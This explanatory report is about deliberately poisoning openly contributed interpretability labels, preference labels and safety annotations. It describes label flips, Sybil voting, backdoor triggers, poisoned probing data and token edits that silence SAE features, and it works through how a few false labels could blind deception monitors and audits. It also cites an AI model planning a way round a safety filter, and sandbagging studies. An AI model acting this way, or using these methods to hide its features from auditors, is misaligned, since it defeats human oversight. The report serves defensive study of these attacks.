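# Deliberate poisoning of openly contributed interpretability labels and safety annotations

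## What are openly contributed labels and safety annotations, and what does it mean to poison them?

Openly contributed labels and safety annotations are records about AI models that people outside a vetted staff can write, edit or vote on. Some are short descriptions of what one part of a model responds to. Others record which of two answers a person preferred, or whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Researchers use these records to inspect models, and developers use them to train models and the safety filters around them. Poisoning such a collection means deliberately adding or altering data so that whatever people build on it goes wrong in a way the poisoner has chosen.

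These collections can contain hundreds of thousands of entries, and few users reread them all. An open collection therefore depends on contributors being honest, or on someone noticing when they are not.

### Features and feature labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes long lists of numbers for each one. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers found that most single units in this activity respond to several unrelated things, so they now look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that becomes active on some kind of input.

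The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. As *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an encoder turns the activity h into a much longer, mostly zero list, z = f(Wh + b). A decoder then reconstructs h as ĥ = Vz + c, and training brings ĥ closer to h. Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of V is that feature's direction inside the model.

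Features come out of an SAE without names, so a person or a program has to write a feature label, a short description of what the feature responds to. According to McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, SAEs produce between 100,000 and 10 million features per model, far more than people can read through. Most labels therefore come from automated labelling, in which a language model writes them from examples that activate each feature.

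For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. Inputs used this way are called the probing dataset. For each feature, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens that activated it, and asked a second language model for a concise description, which became the label. One feature was active in phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention return and reversal. Generating labels this way would cost about $200 per million features. A scoring model then uses the label to predict which further excerpts activate the feature. The hardest excerpts to classify are hard negatives, which resemble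 text that activates the feature but do not activate it. Paulo and colleagues published their labels with Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their labels.

Auditors can use feature labels to interpret a model's behaviour and to choose which features to test. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes an episode in which a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model then planned a way round the block. While it wrote the plan, features that the investigators knew as "policy violation" and as related to secrecy became active, although the text mentioned neither. In a separate experiment on destructive actions, the investigators chose which SAE features to test partly by their labels. These labels were Anthropic's own rather than openly contributed, and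 the investigators could see activating examples next to them. But auditors would also choose by label when using a public collection, and they might never test a dangerous feature with an unremarkable label.

Public labels can also serve as training data for models that label other features. Meng and colleagues trained a new model on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels per SAE so that it could label features nobody had labelled before, and they took their test answers from the same site. Because the public labels "vary substantially in reliability", they first had a language model filter out the vague and badly supported ones. A false label that survived a filter like this could affect what the new model writes about other features.

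### Preference labels, harm labels and red-team datasets

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) writes this record as (x, y, z, w), where x is the prompt, y and z are the two answers, and w is 1 if the rater prefers y and −1 otherwise. In an invented example, x asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, y recommends cold water, and z recommends bleach. The rater prefers y, so w is 1.

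Developers can use such records to train a reward model, which scores answers. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers y to z is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If the cold-water answer scores two points more than the bleach answer, the formula predicts that 88 per cent of raters will prefer it. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same preference labels without a separate reward model. With either method, changing that single 1 to −1 makes the record push the language model towards the bleach answer.

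Some of these records come from the public. LMArena (2025), a website where visitors compare AI models, released 140,000 conversations collected between April and July that year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* describes the process, in which a person writes a prompt, reads two replies, and then picks one, calls a tie or rejects both. Each record in a 2023 release by the same site, also called Arena, contained the names of the two models, the full conversations, the vote and an anonymised user ID.

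A red-team dataset is a collection of prompts written to make a model misbehave, usually with the model's answers and people's ratings of them. One record might hold a request for a phishing email disguised as a scene from a play, the email the model wrote, and a rating of "harmful". That rating is a harm label, which marks whether a prompt or answer is harmful. Real labeling schemes are more detailed. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a public safety dataset, each item is a prompt alone or a prompt with its response, and has at least three annotations drawn from 24 categories. The dataset then reduces these to Safe, Needs Caution or Unsafe, with 22 of the 24 categories counting as Unsafe. A dataset can also include preference labels alongside harm labels. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that PKU-SafeRLHF records helpfulness and safety separately, so a developer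 can train a separate model to score each.

Developers can train a working safeguard on public harm labels without changing them. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter trained on the labels of a public dataset, WildGuardTrain, "directly without modification". Its developers used a language model to add harm categories, but only to examples already labelled Unsafe. Examples labelled Safe were categorised as Benign by default, without further annotation. If someone had wrongly changed a label to Safe, that example would automatically have received the wrong category too. *GLiGuard* calls the WildGuardTrain labels human-annotated, whereas *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* describes the training set as largely synthetic and labelled by GPT-4, with human annotation reserved for the test set. The two accounts conflict even though the dataset comes from a research institute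 rather than anonymous volunteers.

### Honest error and poisoning

Public labels contain many unintentional mistakes. McCann re-examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels among them. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features across 18 layers, and 82.1 per cent of features shared a label with at least one other. Most of these labels are probably true, but they are too vague to pick out one feature. Harm labels vary because public safety datasets differ in their categories and annotation criteria, as *DT-Guard* (2026) points out. Two careful annotators following different guidelines can therefore mark the same prompt differently. In the dataset built for *DT-Guard*, 44,763 items, or 5.5 per cent, fell into a category for borderline cases.

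Careless errors are spread across a collection, while an adversary concentrates errors on chosen items. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 preference labels, 500 of which concern one kind of computer intrusion. If careless raters get 1 per cent of all labels wrong, they make 1,000 errors, about five of which fall among the 500. An adversary who reverses only those 500 labels makes half as many errors. The poisoned collection is more accurate overall than the careless one (99.5 per cent against 99), but a reward model trained on it would have only reversed labels for that kind of intrusion.

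Honest raters' errors also cluster, because raters share habits and misread the same guideline in the same way, but there is no reason for those errors to cluster where a particular party would benefit. A single false record doesn't show whether its author was malicious or tired, because the difference lies in intent and, at best, in the pattern over many records.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes a related distinction between poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance and targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs. The first kind usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics because accuracy drops. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

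Poisoning, as used here, covers both attacks on training and attacks on people who read explanations of a model. NIST uses the word for attacks on training. So does *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which describes data manipulated so that ordinary learning procedures "inadvertently optimize an adversarial objective". But a false feature label may never enter a training run, and in that case it misleads the person reading it. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys attacks of this second kind, which aim to deceive whoever receives an explanation of a model.

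### The ways in

The simplest method is to write a false label. For example, a contributor could write "formal business writing" as the label for a feature that is active on attempts to conceal an action. This changes only the description, not the model or its activity. Where a collection ranks competing labels by votes, the attacker may only need to vote up an existing label that is wrong or too vague to be useful. Sybil accounts, which are many accounts secretly run by one party, make this easier.

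A label flip reverses an existing label and changes nothing else. For example, the preferred answer becomes the rejected one, or Unsafe becomes Safe. Kusaka and colleagues consider a malicious annotator who can only flip labels arguably the most realistic threat to preference data, since annotators normally receive prompts and answers that are already written.

Contributors who can add new records have more freedom, because they choose the text as well as the label. This makes it easier to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model trained on the records shows only when a chosen trigger is in the input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the earliest attacks on language models used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger. The added records don't need false labels. NIST describes clean-label poisoning, in which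 the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them, so checking that every label is correct would not catch it.

Automated labelling can also be attacked through the probing dataset. The labelling model works only from the excerpts it receives, so an attacker who removes the revealing ones, or outnumbers them with innocent ones, can cause a false label even when the labelling procedure is followed honestly. Baniecki and Biecek list this kind of biased sampling among the known attacks on explanations. The choice of text matters even without an attacker. In one SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15 per cent of the features in each layer never became active on their 10 million tokens of web text, which left the labelling model nothing to describe for those features. The figure fell to 1 per cent on a different collection that was closer to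 the SAE's training data.

Finally, an attacker can withhold findings or flood a dataset with useless entries. If a red-teamer finds a prompt that reliably breaks a model and doesn't report it, the published dataset will make the model look safer than it is. This is particularly hard to prove because there is no false record. Flooding a dataset with trivial or duplicate entries buries the useful ones and uses up reviewers' time.

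### Who might do it

NIST sorts attackers by what they want, what they can change and how much they know, and the same scheme fits open collections. An attacker may want to hide a behaviour, so that auditors miss a dangerous feature or a filter lets a certain kind of request through. An attacker may also want to plant a backdoor for later use, which also requires a way to present the trigger to the finished model. Or the attacker may want to discredit the collection, which takes much less care because the attack succeeds when people discover the false entries and stop trusting the rest.

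Access ranges from voting, to writing labels and adding records, to maintaining the collection or the software that generates the labels. NIST regards poisoning as difficult in practice because outsiders normally have no control over training data. An open collection gives a small part of that control to anyone who signs up.

An attacker who knows the whole system is called white-box, one who knows almost nothing about its workings is black-box, and anyone in between is gray-box. Openness also gives attackers more knowledge. The labels that Paulo and colleagues published describe open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a poisoner can check what a feature responds to before lying about it. Kusaka and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the entire labelled dataset, which anyone can do once it is published. Outsiders may not know how maintainers screen contributions,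 but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* notes that an attacker without inside knowledge can still rehearse on a substitute model and transfer the attack to the real one.

People have poisoned data in related systems for profit or to get past a defence. Spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour, according to NIST, and somebody submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that ransomware. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, with no obvious material gain. None of these cases involved feature labels, preference labels or red-team datasets, so the idea that a criminal group or a state would plant a backdoor through public safety data is only an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

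It is also conjecture that a developer would poison feature labels to help its own model pass an audit. The nearest research is on what Baniecki and Biecek call fairwashing, which means manipulating the evidence about a model's reasoning so that the model seems fair. Researchers have built attacks that change a model's explanations or fairness scores while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. This shows that such manipulation is possible, but not that any company has done it. A developer would be unusually well placed to poison labels because it may train the SAE, choose the probing dataset and publish the first labels itself, without fake accounts. It is also likely to know better than any outsider which features an auditor should find.

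## Who can change the public collections, and has anyone abused access like this?

Neuronpedia, the website where Paulo and colleagues published their feature labels, lets anyone with an account add a label or vote on one. But language models wrote most of its labels, so a volunteer has much less influence over the collection than the people who run the labelling software. Open preference collections depend far more on what individual visitors and paid workers enter. People have sabotaged data of this general kind before, in the attacks on Gmail and VirusTotal.

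### Neuronpedia's start as a game

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. According to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), it began as a reference for the neurons, or single units, of GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI language model. Lin soon turned it into a game, hoping to build a "Wikipedia for neurons" that people without technical knowledge could contribute to. The game showed a player one neuron and the text that activated it most strongly. The player then voted for an existing label or wrote a new one, which a language model scored.

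Some weaknesses of open labelling appeared within weeks. The server rejected exact duplicates but accepted near ones, and Lin pointed out that "banana" and "bananas" could split the vote and let a worse label win. Several players worried that seeing other people's answers first would bias their own. Lin gave points for skipping a neuron, because points for voting alone would have encouraged people to vote for bad labels. Each automatic score cost about $0.24, so Lin capped new labels at three per player per day, and later at ten. The cap also limited how quickly one account could fill the site with false labels. Lin listed being unable to contain abusive users or spam among the ways the project might fail.

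During the test period, players wrote more than 3,000 labels but cast only a little over 500 votes, or about one for every six labels. Most labels therefore had no votes, and one or two accounts could have pushed a label to the top. Players also checked more than 2,000 labels in a separate part of the game, but Lin had not yet connected those checks to the scores.

The game collected over 10,000 labels from users, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin closed it and focused on hosting SAEs and tools for researchers, at the direction of the SAE researcher Joseph Bloom. By March 2025 the site covered 11 models and more than 60 million features and similar units, with over 50 million labels (called "explanations" on the site). All the game's labels would make up about 0.02 per cent of that total.

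### Labels written in bulk

A typical label from the later period, on a Neuronpedia page for a feature in the small language model Pythia-70M, reads "descriptors related to visual representations, particularly in scientific or analytical contexts". The page lists gpt-4o-mini as the model that wrote the label and an account called @bot as the requester. It shows no scores or comments, so a visitor has only the generated label and whatever activating examples the page supplies. One page can't establish how many labels lack a score.

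The site's operators can also replace labels on a large scale. In a November 2025 post, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, Neuronpedia reported that it had "refreshed" many of the labels for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs. The operators used a new labelling method they had designed and tested with reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sets listed in the post contain about 1.6 million features. If the operators relabelled all of them, the update changed roughly 160 times as many labels as the game's players ever wrote.

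An attacker with access to this process would not need fake accounts or votes. Changing the labelling model's instructions, or the excerpts it receives, could affect a whole set of features at once. This makes the operators the most valuable target for an attacker. They are also the collection's best protection, because they can remove false labels in bulk if they regenerate them from clean excerpts and stop displaying the old ones.

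Contributors can also generate labels automatically. Each feature page has a button that generates a new label with a language model, and the site's public code includes a script for labelling in batches. A language model may therefore have written a label that a user contributed. Writing a million labels by hand, at one minute each, would take one person more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

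The difference affects how much damage one dishonest contributor could do. Suppose users contributed a million labels. If thousands of people each wrote a few hundred, one dishonest contributor would have little effect. If ten people each ran a batch of equal size, each would be responsible for 100,000 labels.

### Who may add, vote and export

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) lets registered users vote on labels and add new ones. People can log in through GitHub, Apple or Google, and the site stores the email address from that account. Anyone "feeling paranoid" may create a throwaway GitHub account, but the site can't merge accounts later if the person wants credit under their usual name. Users can change their public username at any time.

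This advice is meant to protect privacy, which makes sense for a site meant to attract contributors who distrust online tracking. It also makes Sybil accounts easy to create. The terms set no limit on accounts per person and no waiting period before a new account can vote. On a feature with one machine-written label and no votes, an attacker with three throwaway accounts could add a false label and give it more votes than the machine-written one. Whether that would work depends on how the site orders labels and on any private checks its operators run.

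The terms forbid spamming the site and "trying to abuse the voting system", listing both as examples of illegal use. The operators may ban users who are abusive, mean or harmful to others. The terms don't define vote abuse or mention false labels, so a person who politely adds one plausible but false label from a single account breaks no rule that clearly covers it. The operators could still treat it as harmful behaviour, which they reserve the right to define. The operators also don't guarantee that anything on the site is correct.

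A free account provides a key for uploading a vector, meaning a direction inside a model, through Neuronpedia's programming library. Adding a whole SAE to the shared store requires emailing the maintainer. Under the project's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, contributors generate the feature pages on their own machines and then contact Lin to upload the files. This lets a person screen bulk contributions, but checking who sent pages for 100,000 features and whether the files load is far easier than checking whether each label is true.

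The site has been adding more ways to contribute. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna invited the public to add tools, papers, datasets and notebooks to a crowdsourced map of interpretability research, which editors were also filling in (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). An entry on the map doesn't change any feature label, but it could lead a researcher to a poisoned dataset that the site doesn't host.

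A month later the site began accepting a new kind of labelling model from contributors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe a pair of models, one that translates a model's internal activity into text and one that translates the text back. They found that the first wrote passable labels for some SAE features, although they didn't know why. They also used it to score existing labels by measuring how closely each label's wording matched its description of the feature.

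An attacker who trained such a model could do more harm than one who falsified a single label, because the trainer influences everything the model writes. If the same model also scored labels, a bias in its descriptions could lead it to give good scores to false labels that matched them. This attack is hypothetical, and in May 2026 the site was running only two of these pairs, both trained by Anthropic. Lin and Chanin warned that the models sometimes invent explanations, and they asked for tests "that aren't easily gameable". They also asked contributors not to paste a task into an AI system and send back the output. That request isn't about sabotage, but such submissions take up time that maintainers need to check everything else.

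Downloading data from Neuronpedia is easier than contributing it. The site offers programmatic access to all of its data and full downloads for some SAEs, and its operators can usually prepare another download within 48 hours (*API and Exports*). Under the terms, these exports may include labels that users have written but leave out their email and IP addresses. This protects contributors, but it also means that an outside researcher who suspects one person is behind ten usernames lacks the most useful evidence, which only the site's operators can see.

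Errors are harder to undo once labels have been copied. Since March 2025, anyone has been able to run a private version of the site and import its public labels. Correcting a label on the main site does not change copies that laboratories have already downloaded, or labelling models already trained on that label.

### How open preference data is gathered

Preference collections differ mainly in how many people influence each record. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its harmlessness data. A paid worker tried to get harmful replies out of a model by writing a message, receiving two answers and marking the more harmful one. The other answer became the preferred one in the training data. One person therefore controlled both the prompt and the label. Anthropic later published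 the data.

The company recruited these workers, so an attacker would first have had to get the job. A dishonest worker would then have been hard to distinguish from an honest one with unusual opinions. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, so a rater who disagrees with the researchers on a few dozen chosen prompts doesn't stand out.

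OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, released its dataset in 2023. Some of its more than 13,000 volunteers wrote prompts, and others wrote replies. Several people then reviewed each message and ranked competing replies, and the project merged their rankings into one. Anyone could join, which made entry easier than at Anthropic, but a single false ranking would have been merged with honest ones.

Suppose three randomly chosen reviewers judge each pair of answers by majority vote, and an attacker controls a share p of all reviewers. The attacker holds at least two of the three places with probability 3p² − 2p³. With 5 per cent of the reviewers, the attacker would decide about 0.7 per cent of the pairs, compared with 5 per cent if one reviewer judged each pair alone. The calculation depends on random assignment. If reviewers can choose what they judge, the attacker can send three accounts to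 the same pair and decide the result every time.

In LMArena's 2025 data, as in Anthropic's harmlessness data, the person who writes the prompt also casts the only vote, but LMArena's voters are visitors to a public website rather than recruited workers. The site hides the models' names until the person has voted, which makes it harder to favour a particular company. Hiding the names doesn't stop someone from rewarding a certain kind of answer, because voters can see the answers.

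An attacker who wants to plant chosen prompts with chosen labels can do so most easily on Arena, where they don't have to apply for a job or outvote other reviewers. But they can't know which conversations the site will release, or whether a developer will train on them.

### Sabotage of comparable data

The best-documented attack on a public feedback system targeted Gmail. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described at least four large attempts to mislead the spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers used accounts to report huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", to train the filter to let similar messages through. In this report's terms, these were label flips by Sybil accounts. The campaigns were large enough to stand out in Google's data. Bursztein called them attempts, so his account is better evidence that spammers try this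 than that it works.

A case from 2020 involved submitted examples rather than votes. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had used a program to make many altered versions of the same file and, within a short time, had uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files with security companies. Many of the altered files wouldn't run, but security products still classified them as members of the family. The researchers traced the rise to a common origin because the files were very similar and had identical creation times. It is unclear who did it or why.

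Some recent campaigns have been public protests. In January 2026 *The Register*, a technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain, whose anonymous organisers were said to work in the AI industry. They asked website owners to add links that would lead AI companies' data-collecting programs to deliberately faulty material, such as code with subtle errors. The organisers wanted publicity, so nobody had to detect the campaign. Its effect on any model is unknown. Developers filter the web pages they collect, and a campaign that publishes its plans helps them work out what to filter.

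Reddit users have done something similar for fun. In October 2024, members of its London forum began praising a steakhouse chain popular with tourists, hoping to keep visitors away from restaurants they themselves liked. Their recommendations soon appeared prominently in Google's search results. The participants joked about the plan openly, so journalists could easily explain it. They needed enough people to repeat the same false opinion where a search engine would find it, but no special access or technical skill.

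These cases show that people will poison open data for money, as a protest or as a joke. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because each was noticed for its size or revealed by its own participants. An attacker who reversed 500 carefully chosen preference labels over several months would cause no sudden rise in reports and would have no reason to announce the attack.

### Why no reports of false feature labels is weak evidence

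Neither Lin's history of Neuronpedia nor the site's posts from November 2025, April 2026 and May 2026 mention a deliberate attack on feature labels. This is some evidence against a large and clumsy attack, which the operators would probably have noticed, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

To discover a false label, somebody has to compare it with the text that activates the feature, and people can read only a tiny part of the collection. Suppose an attacker has falsified 100 labels out of 50 million. A team that checked 100,000 at random would have about an 82 per cent chance of finding none of them. A researcher who happened to study one of those features would be much more likely to find the false label, but an attacker would try to make the label dull enough to discourage anyone from studying the feature.

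Even a reader who finds a false label may not recognise it as an attack. Honest labels are often vague, as McCann's "plural nouns" suggests, so the reader is likely to write a better one and move on. Spam filters and malware scanners have staff who look for hostile patterns and customers who complain when something dangerous gets through, but an auditor who skips a feature because of its label never learns that anything was wrong. The evidence can also disappear, since a bulk update may replace the label and users may ask the site to delete their data.

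A more reassuring explanation for the lack of reports is that few people have had much reason to try. A spammer who gets past Gmail's filter can make money the same day. Someone who mislabels a feature in a small open model gains little unless an auditor relies on that label to make a decision. Auditors of the most capable models have mostly used private labels. The incentive would grow if safety reviews came to depend on public labels.

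## Can a false label hide a dangerous feature?

A false label can hide a feature from an auditor who searches by label. If the auditor finds the feature some other way, the label may be just a bad description, so the damage depends on how much the audit relies on labels.

### How labels enter an audit

An auditor looking for signs of deception would naturally start with a text search of the labels. The auditor then reads some of the text that activates each matching feature and discards the irrelevant features. They can inspect when the remaining features activate, set up a monitor that raises an alarm when they do, or suppress them to see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic showed in 2024 that amplifying or suppressing a feature changes a model's responses.

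Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, used the search on Neuronpedia to find features related to harmful concepts, then had a language model check each candidate against text samples. They classed 167 features in Google's model Gemma 2 9B as deceptive. The check could remove a harmless feature with an alarming label, but the search would never have returned a dangerous feature with a harmless label, so the check could not recover it.

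Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of a public SAE in which a feature relevant to cyberattacks was labeled "Portuguese events", so searching the labels for "malware" would not have found it. Switching the feature off made the model less capable of cyberattacks.

Developers also choose features to track and change. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers did both before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that features related to evaluations, including one called "AI safety", became active more often during post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They then steered the model by pushing its internal activity along those features' directions. If a false label had kept one of the features off their list, the researchers would not have measured it or steered with it.

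Labels can matter even when nobody searches them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had been trained not to admit. They had an AI agent investigate each model with different tools. The SAE tool ran 50 prompts through the model and kept the 50 most active features at each token. A language model discarded any features marked as low-level or syntactic, then discarded token positions where the remaining features had no common theme. The first filter would probably have removed a feature falsely labelled "commas in lists", however active it was. A feature falsely labelled with some unrelated subject would have passed that filter, and one odd label among dozens would rarely have made the second filter discard the position.

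Falsifying those labels might have achieved little, though, because true ones barely helped. The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only converse with the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* also suggests that accurate labels help little. The experimenters told a Llama model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, and report recovering up to about 25 per cent of its true capabilities by steering with SAE features. Features related to deception, sandbagging or awareness of being tested did only slightly better than unrelated ones.

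Other evidence makes interpretability tools look more useful. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent investigated a model trained to keep a goal secret. A single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time, and many agents pooling their findings succeeded 42 per cent of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key. The result comes from one model, which the researchers also used while developing the agent, so *AuditBench* is the broader test. Anthropic also found that the agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, which suggests that a misleading early label could waste the whole run.

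False labels can also cause false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the most active feature in Llama 3.3 70B during evaluations had a label about the assistant explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. Auditors might have taken this as evidence of sandbagging, but they can investigate such an alarm and dismiss it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats a recommendation to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about what a feature represents.

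### Five labels in a million

Suppose a collection contains 1,000,000 features, 20 of which concern deception, and an attacker gives five of those 20 harmless labels. That makes only 0.0005 per cent of the labels false, but a search for deception now returns 15 features instead of 20, missing 25 per cent of them. All 15 results are correct, and nothing about them suggests that five are missing.

The consequences depend on what the auditor does next. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever any of the 15 features that were not relabelled becomes active. If every deceptive answer activated three of the 20 features at random, the monitor would miss an answer only when all three were among the relabelled five. That happens in 10 of the 1,140 possible combinations, so the monitor would still catch more than 99 per cent of deceptive answers. If each deceptive answer activated just one feature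 at random, the monitor would miss a quarter of them.

An attacker would choose the features deliberately. Suppose the five are the only features that respond to one kind of deception, such as a model claiming to have run tests that it never ran. The monitor would then miss every case of that kind and work normally on everything else.

Suppressing the 15 known features might expose the attacker. If the model still lied about its tests, an auditor would have reason to look for other features. But the auditor might instead conclude that SAE features are a poor way to control deception, and stop looking.

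A reviewer who reads only the labels can miss many deceptive features even when the labels are honest. When Lermen and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o read the public labels of their 167 deceptive features, it flagged 112 and missed 55, or about a third. They attribute the gap partly to the unclear definition of a deceptive feature and to narrow instructions. At that rate, a label-only review of the 20 features in the example would find about 13 without any tampering, so if false labels hid a few more, the extra misses would be easy to mistake for ordinary error.

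### Changing labels through the probing data

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) reported the first direct experiment on poisoned probing data in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*. They altered the images that a program uses to work out the labels, but did not change the networks or the labelling programs.

They imagined an auditor who wants to know whether an image-recognition network has neurons that respond to specific skin colours. No auditor can collect test images for every possible task, so this one relies on images supplied by others and looks through them for signs of tampering. The developer of a biased network would therefore have a reason to supply images with changes too small to see.

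Srivastava and colleagues tested two labelling methods, Network Dissection and MILAN, and showed that both follow the same three steps:

1. Run the probing images through the network and set a threshold for each neuron, so that only its strongest activity counts. In Network Dissection, this is the top 0.5 per cent.
2. Mark the areas of each image where the neuron's activity exceeds the threshold.
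3. Compare the marked areas with possible concepts, and give the neuron the concept that fits best.

Network Dissection measures how well a concept fits a neuron by dividing the area where the neuron's marked regions and the concept overlap by the total area they cover together. Suppose a neuron's marked regions add up to 1,000 pixels, buses cover 1,200 pixels, and 400 pixels belong to both. The score is 400 / (1,000 + 1,200 − 400), or about 0.22, and the neuron gets the label "bus" if no other concept scores higher. MILAN instead writes a description in words. It scores a description c by log p(c | E) − log p(c), where E is the set of images that activate the neuron most. Subtracting log p(c) penalises descriptions that would suit almost any neuron.

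Random noise was enough to change some labels. The researchers added noise to every image, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the last layer they tested in a scene-recognition network, this changed about 28 per cent of MILAN's descriptions but only 6 per cent of Network Dissection's labels. Raising the standard deviation to 0.05 increased the figures to about 42 and 18 per cent, and the images still looked unchanged.

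The MILAN figures probably overstate the harm. The researchers counted a description as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a cut-off, which they had set by comparing 500 pairs by hand. In their later tests, a change from "birds" to "human faces" counted, but so did a change from "plants" to "green grass", which would hardly mislead an auditor.

Designed changes to the images worked far better than noise. They lowered the neuron's activity on the parts of an image that showed the original concept and raised it on parts that showed another. They changed over 80 per cent of Network Dissection's labels in the higher layers of two networks, while altering no pixel value by more than 4 steps out of 255 and poisoning under 10 per cent of the images. The method designs its changes for one neuron at a time, so this doesn't show that a single poisoned dataset could relabel most of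 a network.

Getting a particular false label was harder. With changes of up to 6 steps, the researchers got the label they wanted for 57 per cent of neurons in the last tested layer of the scene-recognition network, but for only 32 per cent in the last layer of the other network. Someone hiding a feature might not need a particular label, since almost any dull one would do.

In one case, altering 2,532 of 63,296 images, or 4 per cent, changed a neuron's label from "bus" to "bed" in Network Dissection. Changing a label in MILAN required altering 800 of 36,500 images, or about 2 per cent. Even the largest changes reduced the network's accuracy on the supplied images by less than 2 per cent, so an auditor who checked that accuracy would have learned little.

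The labels most useful to an auditor may also be the easiest to corrupt. In the scene-recognition network, designed changes altered every label for an object, object part, scene or material, but altered labels for colours and textures less often. As a concept, deception is more like an object than a colour, but applying this result to language models is a guess.

These experiments all used image networks. Text is made of discrete words, so it has no direct equivalent of a pixel change too small to see. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on feature labels for a language model.

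### Small changes to text

The closest later work on language models concerns the features rather than their labels. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) added up to three tokens to a sentence, or replaced one, and measured how the active SAE features changed. They used Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with an SAE of about 131,000 features. A search program tried many candidate tokens and kept those that changed the features most.

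These edits reduced the overlap between the original and new sets of most active features by 80 to 89 per cent. In one example, the program added the programming term "setImageBitmap" to a sentence about philosophical scepticism. The edits seemed to leave the models' understanding mostly unaffected. In 93 to 100 per cent of the successful attacks sampled, another language model judged that the edit had not notably changed the model's answer to what the original sentence was about.

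Li and colleagues also attacked individual features. They targeted features that were active on one sentence but not on an unrelated one, and switched off 82 to 91 per cent of them. Switching on features that were active only on the unrelated sentence worked 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When they targeted the strongest features in a sentence without reference to a second sentence, they switched off only 23 to 34 per cent. They also switched off several features with clear, consistent labels on Neuronpedia.

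For an auditor, this means a correct label doesn't guarantee a working monitor. A feature correctly labelled "deception" may stay inactive on a deceptive passage if someone has chosen a few of the passage's words to keep the feature inactive. The attack requires access to the model's internal workings and can leave odd words that a reader would notice. Its most demanding form takes about ten minutes for a longer prompt. The researchers didn't test whether edited excerpts would lead an automated labelling program to write a different label, although that is plausible.

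False labels can come from the labeling program itself. Lermen and colleagues found that language models can write misleading labels for harmful features.

### Choosing features without reading their labels

The best reply to these worries is that relabelling a feature doesn't change which text activates it or what effect suppressing it has. Researchers who choose features by their activity can therefore ignore the labels.

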